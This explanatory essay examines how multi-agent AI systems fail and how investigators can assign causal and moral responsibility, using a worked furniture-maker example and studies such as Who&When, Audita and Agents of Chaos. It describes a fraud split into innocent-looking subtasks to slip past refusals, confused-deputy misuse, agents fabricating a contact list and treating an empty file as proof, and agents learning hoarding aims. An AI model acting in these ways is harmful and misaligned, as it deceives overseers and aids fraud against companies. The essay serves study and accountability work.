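Discussion can make matters worse, since developers train models to be agreeable to users and the models are then agreeable to other agents too. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed discussions among agents on medical questions, coding, finance and other subjects. Failing to recover from a mistake or to reach a sound joint decision was a more common problem than making mistakes in the first round, and many failures began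 only after the agents had seen one another's answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a team was estimating a probability and criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another of its cases, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned weak evidence into a confident estimate without checking the evidence. Having each agent commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers removes some of the pressure to agree.

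Shared flaws can also make unconnected customers fail at the same time. Suppose 500 firms use copies of the furniture maker's purchasing agent. If each copy had an independent 2% chance of placing a bad order each month, about ten firms would place one in a typical month, and hardly ever more than twenty. If instead all the copies shared a flaw that a certain kind of news report triggered in one month out of fifty, the average would still be ten firms a month, but all 500 bad orders would come in the same month. Wholesalers could absorb ten bad orders, but 500 would leave many more buyers in the bakery's position. A laboratory that tracked only the average rate of faults would not see the difference between the two cases.

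### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

When a lead agent divides a job among workers, each worker may see only its own part. Suppose a fraudster wants to trick companies into paying invoices to his account. He asks one agent to list the people who handle payments at fifty firms, a second to write a polite notice about a change of bank details, and a third to register a web address that looks like a real supplier's. Each part alone looks like ordinary office work, although an agent that received the whole request would probably refuse it.

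The same thing can happen without a fraudster. A lead agent may pass on its instructions without the context that would have made a worker object, or it may ask a worker to do something that the lead agent itself isn't permitted to do. Security specialists call the second case a confused deputy, and Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to it because developers don't generally train them to question whether a request is authorised. They also warn that agents could combine pieces of personal data, each harmless alone, into a breach of privacy that nobody would foresee from any single assessment.

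This mechanism follows from how delegation works, but these examples don't show how often it causes harm. A worker's log may contain nothing wrong, and there is no point asking whether the worker should have refused if it couldn't have known what its work was for. Investigators should instead ask who could see the whole task, which may be the lead agent, the company running it, or only the person who divided the work.

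### Conventions nobody wrote

Groups of agents can also settle on habits that no designer gave them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this with a game. The researchers repeatedly picked two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its own last five games, but its instructions did not mention the larger group. With three of the four models tested, the group had settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round.

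Every letter was as good as any other, but some became the convention far more often. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Agents based on Llama 3.1 began without a detectable preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time in their first game. By the third game this had risen to 56.3%, because experience affected their choices differently for the two letters. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q next in only 45.1%. As M became more common, more agents met it and adopted it.

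This bias comes from a property of the individual agents, but testing them with empty memories would have missed it. The researchers exposed it by giving single agents different histories and comparing their choices. An investigator could do the same with the memories agents had built up before an incident.

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In the 2% case the group had 48 members, so one such agent was enough. A comparable experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%. An outsider might therefore be able to change how a group of agents behaves by controlling very few of them, though we can't infer from a letter game with models from 2023 and 2024 how few it would take in a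 real company.

### Agents that set off one another's actions

One agent's output often leads another to act. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make six agents fail. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, lasting memories and access to shared chat servers, and they could rewrite their own instructions. A timer prompted each agent every half hour to check for anything that needed its attention. The paper's eleven cases include agents that got caught in loops and wasted computing resources, passed unsafe practices to one another, and spread defamatory claims. Interaction could also help. In one failed attack, the agents coordinated over a suspicious request.

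The study shows that such failures can happen with capable models and ordinary tools, but not how often they would happen in normal use, since the researchers were trying to cause them. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the timers to pursue a goal on their own.

Agents can get stuck in a loop even when none of them is faulty. Suppose each message in a shared channel has a 30% chance of drawing a reply from each of the other agents. With four agents, a message prompts 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 replies on average, so one message leads to about ten in all before the exchange dies out. Adding a fifth agent raises the average to 1.2, and the exchange may never end. Each agent follows the same rule as before, so the administrator who added the fifth will find no fault in any of them.

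Agents can also spread errors to each other through a shared file. In the AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3, working with three other agents to organise an event, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, while people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Using models from different developers did not prevent the error from spreading.

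### When a learned objective meets other agents

None of these mechanisms requires an agent with an aim of its own, but a learned objective can make them worse. Copies that share a tendency may reinforce it in one another. In the letter game, agents that could choose from the whole alphabet strongly preferred A, and their groups converged on A every time. Suppose the 500 purchasing agents have a slight learned preference for full warehouses. Each looks up what similar firms bought last month and orders 5% more. The average order then grows by 5% a month and is 80% higher after a year. Someone who tested one agent against fixed figures would find an excess of 5%, which few people would think worth correcting.

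Training in the company of other agents can also produce aims that nobody chose. The earlier account of training treated a model's score as depending only on its own policy, *B*(*π*). When other agents are present, the score also depends on theirs:

*B*(*π*, *π*₂, …, *π*ₙ)

Training then selects whatever does well among those particular partners. This is how the agent learned to follow its partner through the coloured spheres, and how the pricing programs learned to retaliate against price cuts. If the partners are learning too, the training conditions change as they learn, in ways no designer has specified. For example, a laboratory might train purchasing agents together in a simulated market where stock often runs out. Agents that order before the others would score best, and they might acquire the aim of getting ahead of other buyers. They would then hoard even in a market with plenty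 of stock. But the two experiments used small simulated worlds and do not show that large language models acquire aims this way.

A convention differs from a learned objective, even if both lead to the same orders. The agents in the letter game kept their convention in their memories, and their weights never changed. An investigator can tell the two apart by restarting the agents with empty memories. If a single fresh agent overfills the warehouse, training is the more likely cause. If fresh agents overfill it only after working together, interaction contributed, and retraining the model may be less useful than changing what the agents can see of each other's work.

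### Can a group be an optimiser?

Some researchers suggest that a group of agents might have goals of its own. In one sense this is easy to arrange. If the purchasing service used three separate agents to draft, score and place orders, the group would search by an explicit objective, although no agent would do so alone. But the software company would have written the scoring rule and could read it. A group could also acquire an objective that nobody gave it, which would be more troubling.

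Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents that pass work to one another. Such a network would have no obvious moment of arrival, so people might not recognise it at once. They compare groups of agents to corporations and, drawing on philosophical work on group agency, suggest that a group may have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. They say that their proposals concern future networks, not the agents in use now.

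A group's decision can differ from its members' views. For example, three agents vote on whether to order boxes. Company policy allows an order only if stock is low, the range is still selling and the price is fair, so the agents vote on each condition separately.

| | Stock is low | Range still sells | Price is fair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Don't order |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Don't order |
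| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Don't order |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Order |

All three agents would have declined the order, but the group places it. The group's decision depends on the voting procedure as well as on what its members think. This doesn't give the group a goal, because the group isn't comparing plans or working towards anything.

*Institutional AI* makes the bolder claim that agents which are each aligned in isolation can form new goals as a coalition. It concludes that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default". That conclusion is well supported, since a blocked doorway or a runaway chat can occur without any unsafe agent. There is much less evidence for the claim about new goals. The paper cites experiments on collusion and work by Riedl and colleagues, who found that groups of language models can hold information about an outcome that no member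 holds alone. These results are evidence of coordination, but they do not show that a group represents an objective and searches for ways to achieve it. Part of the paper's argument also concerns hidden goals that individual agents already had and that interaction brings out, which would not be new goals of the group.

One could look for a group goal with the same test used on the purchasing agent, by blocking one route and seeing whether the system finds another. In the letter game, one model's groups abandoned the weaker letter and moved to the stronger one with no stubborn agents to push them. This resembles the pursuit of a goal, but a marble also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl without having one. In the AI Village, the agents tried different routes to the missing list, and Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. But each of those agents was individually looking for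 the list, so a separate group goal isn't needed to explain what happened. That a group can be an undesigned optimiser is therefore still a hypothesis. Investigators can describe what a group tended to bring about, but they should explain it by the members and their connections until a test shows that this isn't enough.

### How far better single agents would help

Most of these failures may be temporary. Raising the reliability of each step from 98% to 99.9% raises the chance that a ten-step job succeeds from 82% to 99%, and Reid and colleagues agree that the reliability of single agents largely determines how often errors cascade. The figures in MAST and the letter game come from models that laboratories have since improved on. Giving in to a majority and failing to ask for missing information, such as an airport, are weaknesses of individual models that better training could reduce. A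 company with one very capable agent may not need a team. Cemri and colleagues note that teams often perform little better than single agents on popular benchmarks.

They reply that better models will not be enough. When they redesigned teams without changing the underlying model, success rates rose by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. This shows that organisation matters, but a better model might have helped as much or more. To find out, researchers would have to vary the model and the team's organisation separately on the same tasks. The results of Pitre and colleagues partly support the reply, since many of the failures they studied began when agents saw each other's answers. But a model that held on to a correct answer under pressure would avoid some of those failures.

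Whether better agents would prevent these failures probably depends on the mechanism. They should make many fewer hand-off errors. Shared flaws would become rarer but not independent, so the 500 firms might go ten times as long before a bad month and still all fail in the same one. Skill is little help to a worker that sees only one harmless part of a fraud, or to two agents that each take the shortest path to the same doorway. Those problems have to be fixed by whoever assigns the parts or lays out the paths, and if the agents met by accident, there may be no one in that role.

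## Tracing a harm to particular agents and causes

The investigator still has to measure how much the furniture maker's purchasing agent and the wholesaler's pricing agent each contributed to the March bill. The wholesaler agrees to lend her a copy of its agent.

### Swapping agents and rerunning the month

She builds a simulated March from the companies' real stock and sales figures. Before running it, she defines the harm as box orders of more than £100,000 in the month. She also prepares a neutral replacement for each agent, such as a simple program that orders only what the sales forecast requires for the purchasing agent, and a fixed price list for the pricing agent. She then runs the month 1,000 times with each combination of agents and replacements. The results below are invented.

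| Who buys | Who sets prices | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | Fixed list | 1% |
| Purchasing agent | Fixed list | 2% |
| Simple program | Pricing agent | 3% |
| Purchasing agent | Pricing agent | 21% |

Harm occurs in 1% of runs with neither agent, because a big order for chairs occasionally requires that many boxes. The purchasing agent alone adds one percentage point and the pricing agent alone adds two. If these effects simply added up, the two agents together would cause harm in 4% of runs. The actual figure is 21%, so the interaction term is 17 points:

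21 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 17

Here most of the harm appears only when both agents run. If the purchasing agent had instead caused harm in 20% of runs against fixed prices, and the pricing agent had made little difference, the investigator would look for the fault in the purchasing agent and use the earlier tests to distinguish a learned objective from a lack of skill.

That doesn't rule out a learned objective. The purchasing agent may set off the price spiral because it keeps buying boxes for the dropped range. She can check by repeating the last combination with the one-line instruction that stopped most of those purchases before. If the rate stays near 21%, the agents' reactions to each other are enough to explain the harm. If it falls to 5%, the spiral usually needed a buyer with the wrong aim, so both explanations are correct.

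The size of the interaction term depends on the rate of harm expected without interaction. The purchasing agent alone doubles the rate of harm, and the pricing agent alone triples it. If the risks are assumed to multiply, the expected rate for the pair is 6%, which leaves 15 percentage points unexplained instead of 17. The choice hardly matters here, but if the pair had caused harm in 6% of runs, there would be a small interaction if the risks were assumed to add and none if they were assumed to multiply.

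The test also takes many runs. With 1,000 runs for each combination, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction term is about 14 to 20 points. With 40, the number she used in her earlier tests, it would be roughly 2 to 32. The number of combinations doubles with each added agent, from four for two agents to 1,024 for ten. In a large group she would have to swap whole blocks of agents or try only a sample of the combinations.

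### What a Shapley share means

Together the two agents raise the rate of harm by 20 points, from 1% to 21%. Replacing only the purchasing agent would lower the rate by 18 points, and replacing only the pricing agent would lower it by 19. These reductions add up to 37 points because each includes the whole effect of the interaction, so they can't be treated as shares of the 20-point increase.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It brings in the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect on the rate:

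Purchasing agent: ½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × (21 − 3) = 9.5

Pricing agent: ½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (21 − 2) = 10.5

Each agent gets its solo effect plus half of the 17-point interaction term. The even split comes from the formula and is not a finding about the agents. It would be the same even if one agent had behaved normally and the other outrageously.

The shares measure how much each agent raised the chance of harm compared with its replacement, not whether its owner broke a rule, knew of the danger or could easily have prevented it. Suppose the wholesaler had warned its customers that its prices respond quickly to orders, and the furniture maker had ignored the warning. Most people would then put more of the blame on the furniture maker, but the shares would still be 9.5 and 10.5. The shares also don't show that the cost should be divided 47.5% to 52.5%.

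Shares also depend on which agents the investigator includes. If the furniture maker had a payment program that should have held large orders for approval but didn't, including it as a third agent could change the shares of both other agents. Shares also don't show what an agent was trying to do. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes separate measures of agency and intention for analysing unintended harm after the event.

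### Choosing what to compare an agent with

A fixed price list is only one possible replacement for the pricing agent. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use a more demanding comparison. To measure the effect of some agents, they assume that all the others do whatever would make the harm least likely.

Their example is a snowy junction where two cars approach at right angles. If neither brakes, they will certainly crash. If the first car brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes. If only the first had failed to brake, the chance of a crash would have been 0.6, and if only the second had, it would have been 0.2. Even with both braking it would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The Shapley formula then gives

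First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, since the snow might have caused a crash whatever they did. This captures the idea that an agent with more power to prevent a harm bears more responsibility for it, though Mu and Najib don't offer it as a theory of moral responsibility.

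Their method would give a different result from the investigator's for the March order. The wholesaler could have refused any unusually large order, and the furniture maker could have stopped buying. If the baseline were the most preventive behaviour open to each company, the rate of harm would be zero in every combination except the last, so each agent's share would be 10.5 points. The investigator's baseline seems more useful in a dispute between these companies, because nobody expects a wholesaler to turn away trade. But she has to defend her view of what ordinary behaviour would have been, and the companies may disagree with it.

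### When each cause would have been enough

So far the investigator has compared rates. To say what caused a particular loss, people usually ask whether it would have happened but for a certain act. Suppose a toy company's agent also ordered boxes on the morning the bakery found none. Its order and the furniture maker's were each large enough to empty the warehouse, and the wholesaler divided its stock between them. If either order hadn't been placed, the other would have taken all the stock. The but-for test therefore gives the wrong answer, that neither order caused the bakery's loss.

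Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on a definition of causation that deals with such cases. An act can count as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some change to the other circumstances. (Further conditions exclude changes that would create a false connection.) They define the degree of responsibility as

1 / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. The bakery's loss depends on the furniture maker's order once we remove the toy company's. That is one change, so each order has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

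Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every winning vote is decisive and has a degree of 1.

| Result | Degree of responsibility of each winning vote | Shapley share of each winning vote |
|---|---|---|
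| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |

Degrees of responsibility, unlike Shapley shares, needn't add up to the whole outcome. The six winning votes in the close election, for example, have a combined degree of 6. A degree measures how close an act came to being decisive, so we can't use it directly to divide a bill.

A harder problem arises when one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Under Chockler and Halpern's method, her throw is a cause. Billy's is also a cause if the description of the event includes only who threw, but not if it also includes whose rock hit. Similarly, if the furniture maker's order emptied the warehouse at 9.02 and the wholesaler rejected the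 toy company's at 9.05, only the furniture maker's order caused the bakery's loss. A log that listed the orders but not the times or the rejection would not show which company's order caused it.

Richard Wright's NESS test is a legal answer to the problem of sufficient causes. It counts something as a cause if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the test with the structural definition. In the 11–0 election, any six votes are sufficient for victory and each of the six is necessary to that set, so every vote passes the test. Mu and Najib start from this test to decide whether an agent bears any responsibility before they calculate how much.

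An investigator who swaps agents one at a time will miss causes that duplicate each other. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, show this with a simulated robot crossing the path of some pedestrians. They count the moves open to one pedestrian, then replace another agent's move with the expected one, which in their simulations is to stand still, and count again. The robot and a second pedestrian block the same two moves, so replacing either one's move changes nothing, but replacing both frees the two moves. George and colleagues therefore test groups as well as individuals, and rank agents in tiers. Agents that restrict someone by themselves or jointly come first, followed by those that add a restriction only because of what the higher-ranked agents are doing. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which is a manageable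 number to test, but the number of possible groups soon becomes too large.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, taking into account what a person believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten, for example, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman who has it bears a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others bear 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Both measures deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, so establishing moral blame requires further argument.

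### How well automated methods find the culprit

These methods assume that someone has already narrowed the possible causes to a short list. A team of agents may exchange over a hundred messages on a single task, and reading them all is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which contains 184 failures by 127 agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems for particular questions, but one, Magentic-One, was a carefully designed team of five agents. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled those by discussion, so the answer key is partly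 a matter of opinion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the agent and the step. The best average accuracy for naming the agent was 53.5%, which the model achieved by reading the whole log at once. Choosing at random would have averaged about 21%. The best average for naming the step was 14.2%, which the model achieved by reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it saw. This was hardly better than choosing at random, which would have averaged about 12%. Accuracy on steps fell almost to zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

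Naming the right agent may not mean much either. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, because an agent may act many times in a log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore also grades models' reasons and their accounts of what the agent should have done, although another language model does the grading.

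Part of the difficulty was that the Who&When logs record what agents wrote but not what they were given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that in at least 21% of Who&When cases nobody could reliably identify the cause from these logs. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, including instructions, inputs and system details. Their best method for reading these records identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step where the failure arose in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system details, the same method scored about 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun the system from suspicious points raised its scores only slightly, to 66.7% and 33.3%. Complete records would therefore probably help an investigator more than the ability to rerun the system.

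Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far for identifying the step that caused a failure in Who&When, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method improved on the previous best by 3.45 percentage points for the hand-designed team and 4.40 for the others. It works backwards from the failure, traces which messages passed the error on, and picks up to four candidate steps. A language model then judges whether correcting each candidate would have prevented the failure, without rerunning anything, so the final choice depends on one model's opinion of what other models would have done.

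The benchmarks also define the right answer differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent made the decisive error, because correcting that step would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. An investigator who quotes a tool's result should know which definition it uses, because the two agents may belong to different companies.

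Some harms have no culprit, but language models may name one anyway. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) gave language models simulated accidents that nobody had caused and told them that "none" was an acceptable answer. The models still named someone every time. The Who&When benchmark can't reveal this tendency because every case in it has a culprit.

Automated attribution is more useful for finding patterns across many runs than for explaining a single failure. On the logs from Magentic-One, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer with hundreds of failed runs could use that to decide what to repair. Someone harmed by a single run could safely use automated attribution only as a suggestion of where to start reading the log.

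### Why the records must be trustworthy

Every method described so far depends on the records being reliable. Companies mostly keep logs to fix bugs, and such a log may not prove who wrote an entry, in what order the entries arrived or whether any are missing. Once money is at stake, each company has a reason to dispute the others' logs and perhaps to edit its own. Agents can also leave misleading records without anyone intending it, such as the empty file that the AI Village agents took as proof that a contact list existed. Falsified records were a problem in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

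Du and Chen designed their system, Audita, to secure the records first and assign responsibility afterwards. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states what effect the new message should have. At the end of each fixed period, a recorder publishes a short code computed from all the messages in that period. Changing any message would change the code, so a company that holds a copy of the code can detect later tampering by anyone else.

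To analyse a harm, Audita starts with the messages that pass these checks. It discards any command whose intended effect never reached the outcome, such as the toy company's rejected order. It then grades the remaining causes with a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, and reruns the system without each reported cause to check that the risk of harm falls. Finally, it reports whether each agent had a duty and breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and how serious the harm was. An omission can also count as a cause, for example if a supervisor should have ordered a machine to stop and didn't.

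Du and Chen tested this against forgery. With an unsigned copy of the record, forged entries made an innocent agent look responsible in all 450 trials. With the signed record, the forged entries failed the checks and the verdict didn't change. Audita can't stop someone from deleting entries, but it can detect the gap and report a range for each agent's responsibility instead of a single figure. The range contained the true value in all 450 deletion trials.

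Signatures can't stop an agent from misusing its own key. For example, a dishonest agent could follow the rule "if the victim's routine message arrives, send the harmful command". The victim's message is then a cause of the harm, and Audita gave the victim a degree of responsibility of 1 in all 600 trials of such attacks. But it never found the victim culpable, because the victim had breached no duty. This protection depends on somebody having written down the duties in advance. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

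On teams of language models solving arithmetic problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.170 (zero would be perfect), compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the whole log. The comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen calculated the correct answers from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, and a judge that names one culprit can't match an answer that divides responsibility between two. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while language-model judges scored between 41.3% and 51.1%.

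The evidence so far comes from simulations and small test systems, not from real disputes between companies. Audita also misses anything agents communicate outside the recorded channel. Its finding on responsibility is therefore still a proposal, and Du and Chen describe it as an input to legal judgement, not an apportionment of liability. The case for signed and complete records is stronger, because an investigator needs them whichever theory of causation she uses.

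### What reruns can't recover

The investigator's 21% is an estimate of how often harm occurs when these two agents deal with each other in a month like March. They avoided harm in the other 79% of her runs, so she can't learn from the rate alone why they didn't on the real occasion.

Of every 100 runs with both agents, 21 end in harm. When she replaces the purchasing agent, three do. So at least 18 of the 21 (86%) needed the purchasing agent, because at most three would have ended in harm without it. By the same reasoning, at least 19 of the 21 (90%) needed the pricing agent. If March was a typical harmful run, each agent was very probably necessary for the harm. But the records may show that it wasn't typical. For example, if a retailer ordered 2,000 chairs on 3 March, the bill might have passed £100,000 whichever agents the companies had used.

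An exact replay would give a more definite answer, but it is rarely possible. According to Du and Chen, it requires the same model weights, the same random seeds and a server that handles one request at a time, since even grouping requests can change the rounding in the model's calculations. Most companies use models that a provider runs for many customers at once and may update or withdraw. With such models, a rerun can provide only statistical evidence. Even an exact replay is limited evidence of what would have happened if the agent had sent a different message, because the investigator has to choose the replacement, and a slightly different wording might lead the other agent to a different decision.

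To get closer to the real event, she can use the records to restore both agents' memories and messages as they stood before each March order, then run the rest of the month many times from that point. Suppose harm follows in 21% of runs from the start of the month, 26% after the first order, 83% after the second and 90% after the third. She would then concentrate on the second order and on what each agent had read just before it. For this she needs reliably timed records of the agents' inputs as well as their orders. If the companies kept only invoices, she can report how often a pair of agents like this runs up such a bill, but she can't show how these two did it in March.

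## Moral responsibility when nobody intended or foresaw the harm

Suppose the companies kept good records, and the investigator concludes that the March bill would not have arisen without both agents. The purchasing agent had learned to keep shelves full, and the wholesaler's agent raised its prices as orders sped up. Nobody at the laboratory, the software company, the furniture maker or the wholesaler intended or foresaw the result. The bakery's owner, who lost a week's trade, wants to know whether anyone is to blame.

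### Control and knowledge

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, lists four conditions for holding a person morally responsible. She must be capable of moral agency, have contributed to the harm, have had enough control over what happened, and have known enough about what she was doing. A driver who has a first, unexpected seizure at the wheel lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge.

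In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that when a machine learns, people no longer meet the conditions of control and knowledge that responsibility requires. He starts with ordinary products, such as candles. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Operating instructions, written or unwritten, give the user control by letting her predict what the product will do.

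Matthias argues that manufacturers can't fully predict or control a machine that changes its behaviour in use. He imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The system had adjusted its own settings since it was installed, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Better programming would not remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", in which it can't fairly hold anyone responsible for some of the harm they cause.

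The argument is weaker for the purchasing agent. Its memory grows, but its weights stay as they were at release, so the laboratory could have tested the same model that later bought the boxes. Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge, writing in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors or help to settle responsibility. But people blame a drunk driver for a crash because he knew that drunk drivers crash more often, even though he did not know that he would crash that night. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though he treats this as a separate point.

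### Four gaps, and whether they matter

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four problems. They call it the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their actions to one another, for example if the bakery's owner asks why the furniture maker needed so many boxes and the clerk doesn't know. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor won't disclose how its software allocates welfare benefits. The fourth gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. For example, an engineer at the laboratory might believe that what happens in customers' warehouses is not her concern.

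These gaps need different remedies. Good records might let the clerk explain the order even if nobody deserves blame for it, and finding someone to blame might explain very little. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think culpability gaps are harmful because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful. Victims are also less likely to receive compensation, and their resentment has no proper target, which can encourage a search for scapegoats. Large bureaucracies and companies also produce these gaps, and did so before learning machines existed.

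Other writers think the gap does little harm. The simplest version of this view is that the gap is acceptable whenever AI reduces the total number of deaths or injuries. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this ignores individual rights and the question of who bears the risk. They take a version by Simpson and Müller more seriously. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They would accept the same for AI if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

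Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think the comparison with bridges comes close to assuming the answer, because engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, while people still dispute what it involves for AI. The objection is fair, but it should weaken as particular failures become well known. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that talk of gaps in medicine reveals obligations that health professionals have independently of any AI. Similarly, the furniture maker had a duty to monitor its spending long before it had an agent.

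### How each cause affects control and knowledge

If the discount reward caused the March order, someone at the software company probably meets both conditions. The company chose the reward, and a few minutes' thought would have shown that bigger orders earn bigger discounts. If the cause was instead that the agent misread a bundle of 25 boxes as a single box, the company still had control through its testing. Whether it should have known about the mistake depends on whether an ordinary test with a real catalogue would have exposed it.

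With a learned objective, the laboratory did not choose the agent's goal, though it chose to train the model in simulated companies whose sales always grew. It may also have known that training can instil the wrong aim, since researchers had demonstrated this with the misplaced coin in 2022. It is hard to say how specific this knowledge must be for the laboratory to be to blame. If it is enough to know that models sometimes learn wrong aims, every developer, however careful, is to blame for every such failure. Requiring the laboratory to have known that this model valued full warehouses would mean that developers are hardly ever to blame, and would give them a reason not to investigate what their models have learned.

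It seems more reasonable to ask what a sensible search would have found. In the investigator's tests, the agent ordered useless boxes in 34 of 40 runs, so even a small trial with a discontinued product would have exposed the problem. Companies often discontinue products, so the laboratory should probably have run such a trial. It would have a much better excuse if the fault had appeared once in 500 runs, in circumstances nobody had met before.

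When agents interact, harm can result even if each company met its own duty. Suppose the wholesaler tested its pricing agent on records of ordinary buyers, the furniture maker tested its purchasing agent on past price lists, and both agents passed. Either company could have set a cap, so both had some control. Whether they should have known that they needed one depends on whether they should have asked each other how their agents would respond. That is a lot to expect of the first companies to face such a spiral, but it is more reasonable once the trade is familiar with them.

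### Blame for taking the risk

Nobody could have predicted the particular orders of March, but the person who decided to deploy an agent with no spending limit could have known there was some chance of a ruinous order. If she deserves blame, it is for imposing that risk, and blame for that requires only that she had a rough idea of how large the risk was. She could therefore be to blame even if, as Matthias points out, nobody can predict a particular error.

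However, if people are blamed for the risks they take, luck can't make one firm more blameworthy than another. Suppose 500 firms run the same agent in the same way and only one firm's agent places a ruinous order. That firm took no greater risk than the other 499, so it is no more to blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin made this point about the owners of self-driving cars, and proposed that all users of a type of car should bear responsibility together. Thoma (2022) notes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that holding the company that sells the cars responsible would also remove the role of luck. Either way, the bakery's owner could blame people for running a risk but not for her lost week in particular. She may find that unsatisfying, but running the risk may be the only thing anyone did wrong.

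Running a risk isn't always wrong. Every delivery van puts pedestrians in some danger, but few people object to deliveries. Anyone who blames people for taking risks therefore needs a way to tell which risks are acceptable.

### Acting through a proxy

Porter offers a test based on delegation. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting gives up direct control over how he does it, because that is the point of asking him. She still has to answer for the result, since he acts in her place and with her authority. Merely starting something isn't enough to make a person responsible. Someone who organises a cricket match, for instance, isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

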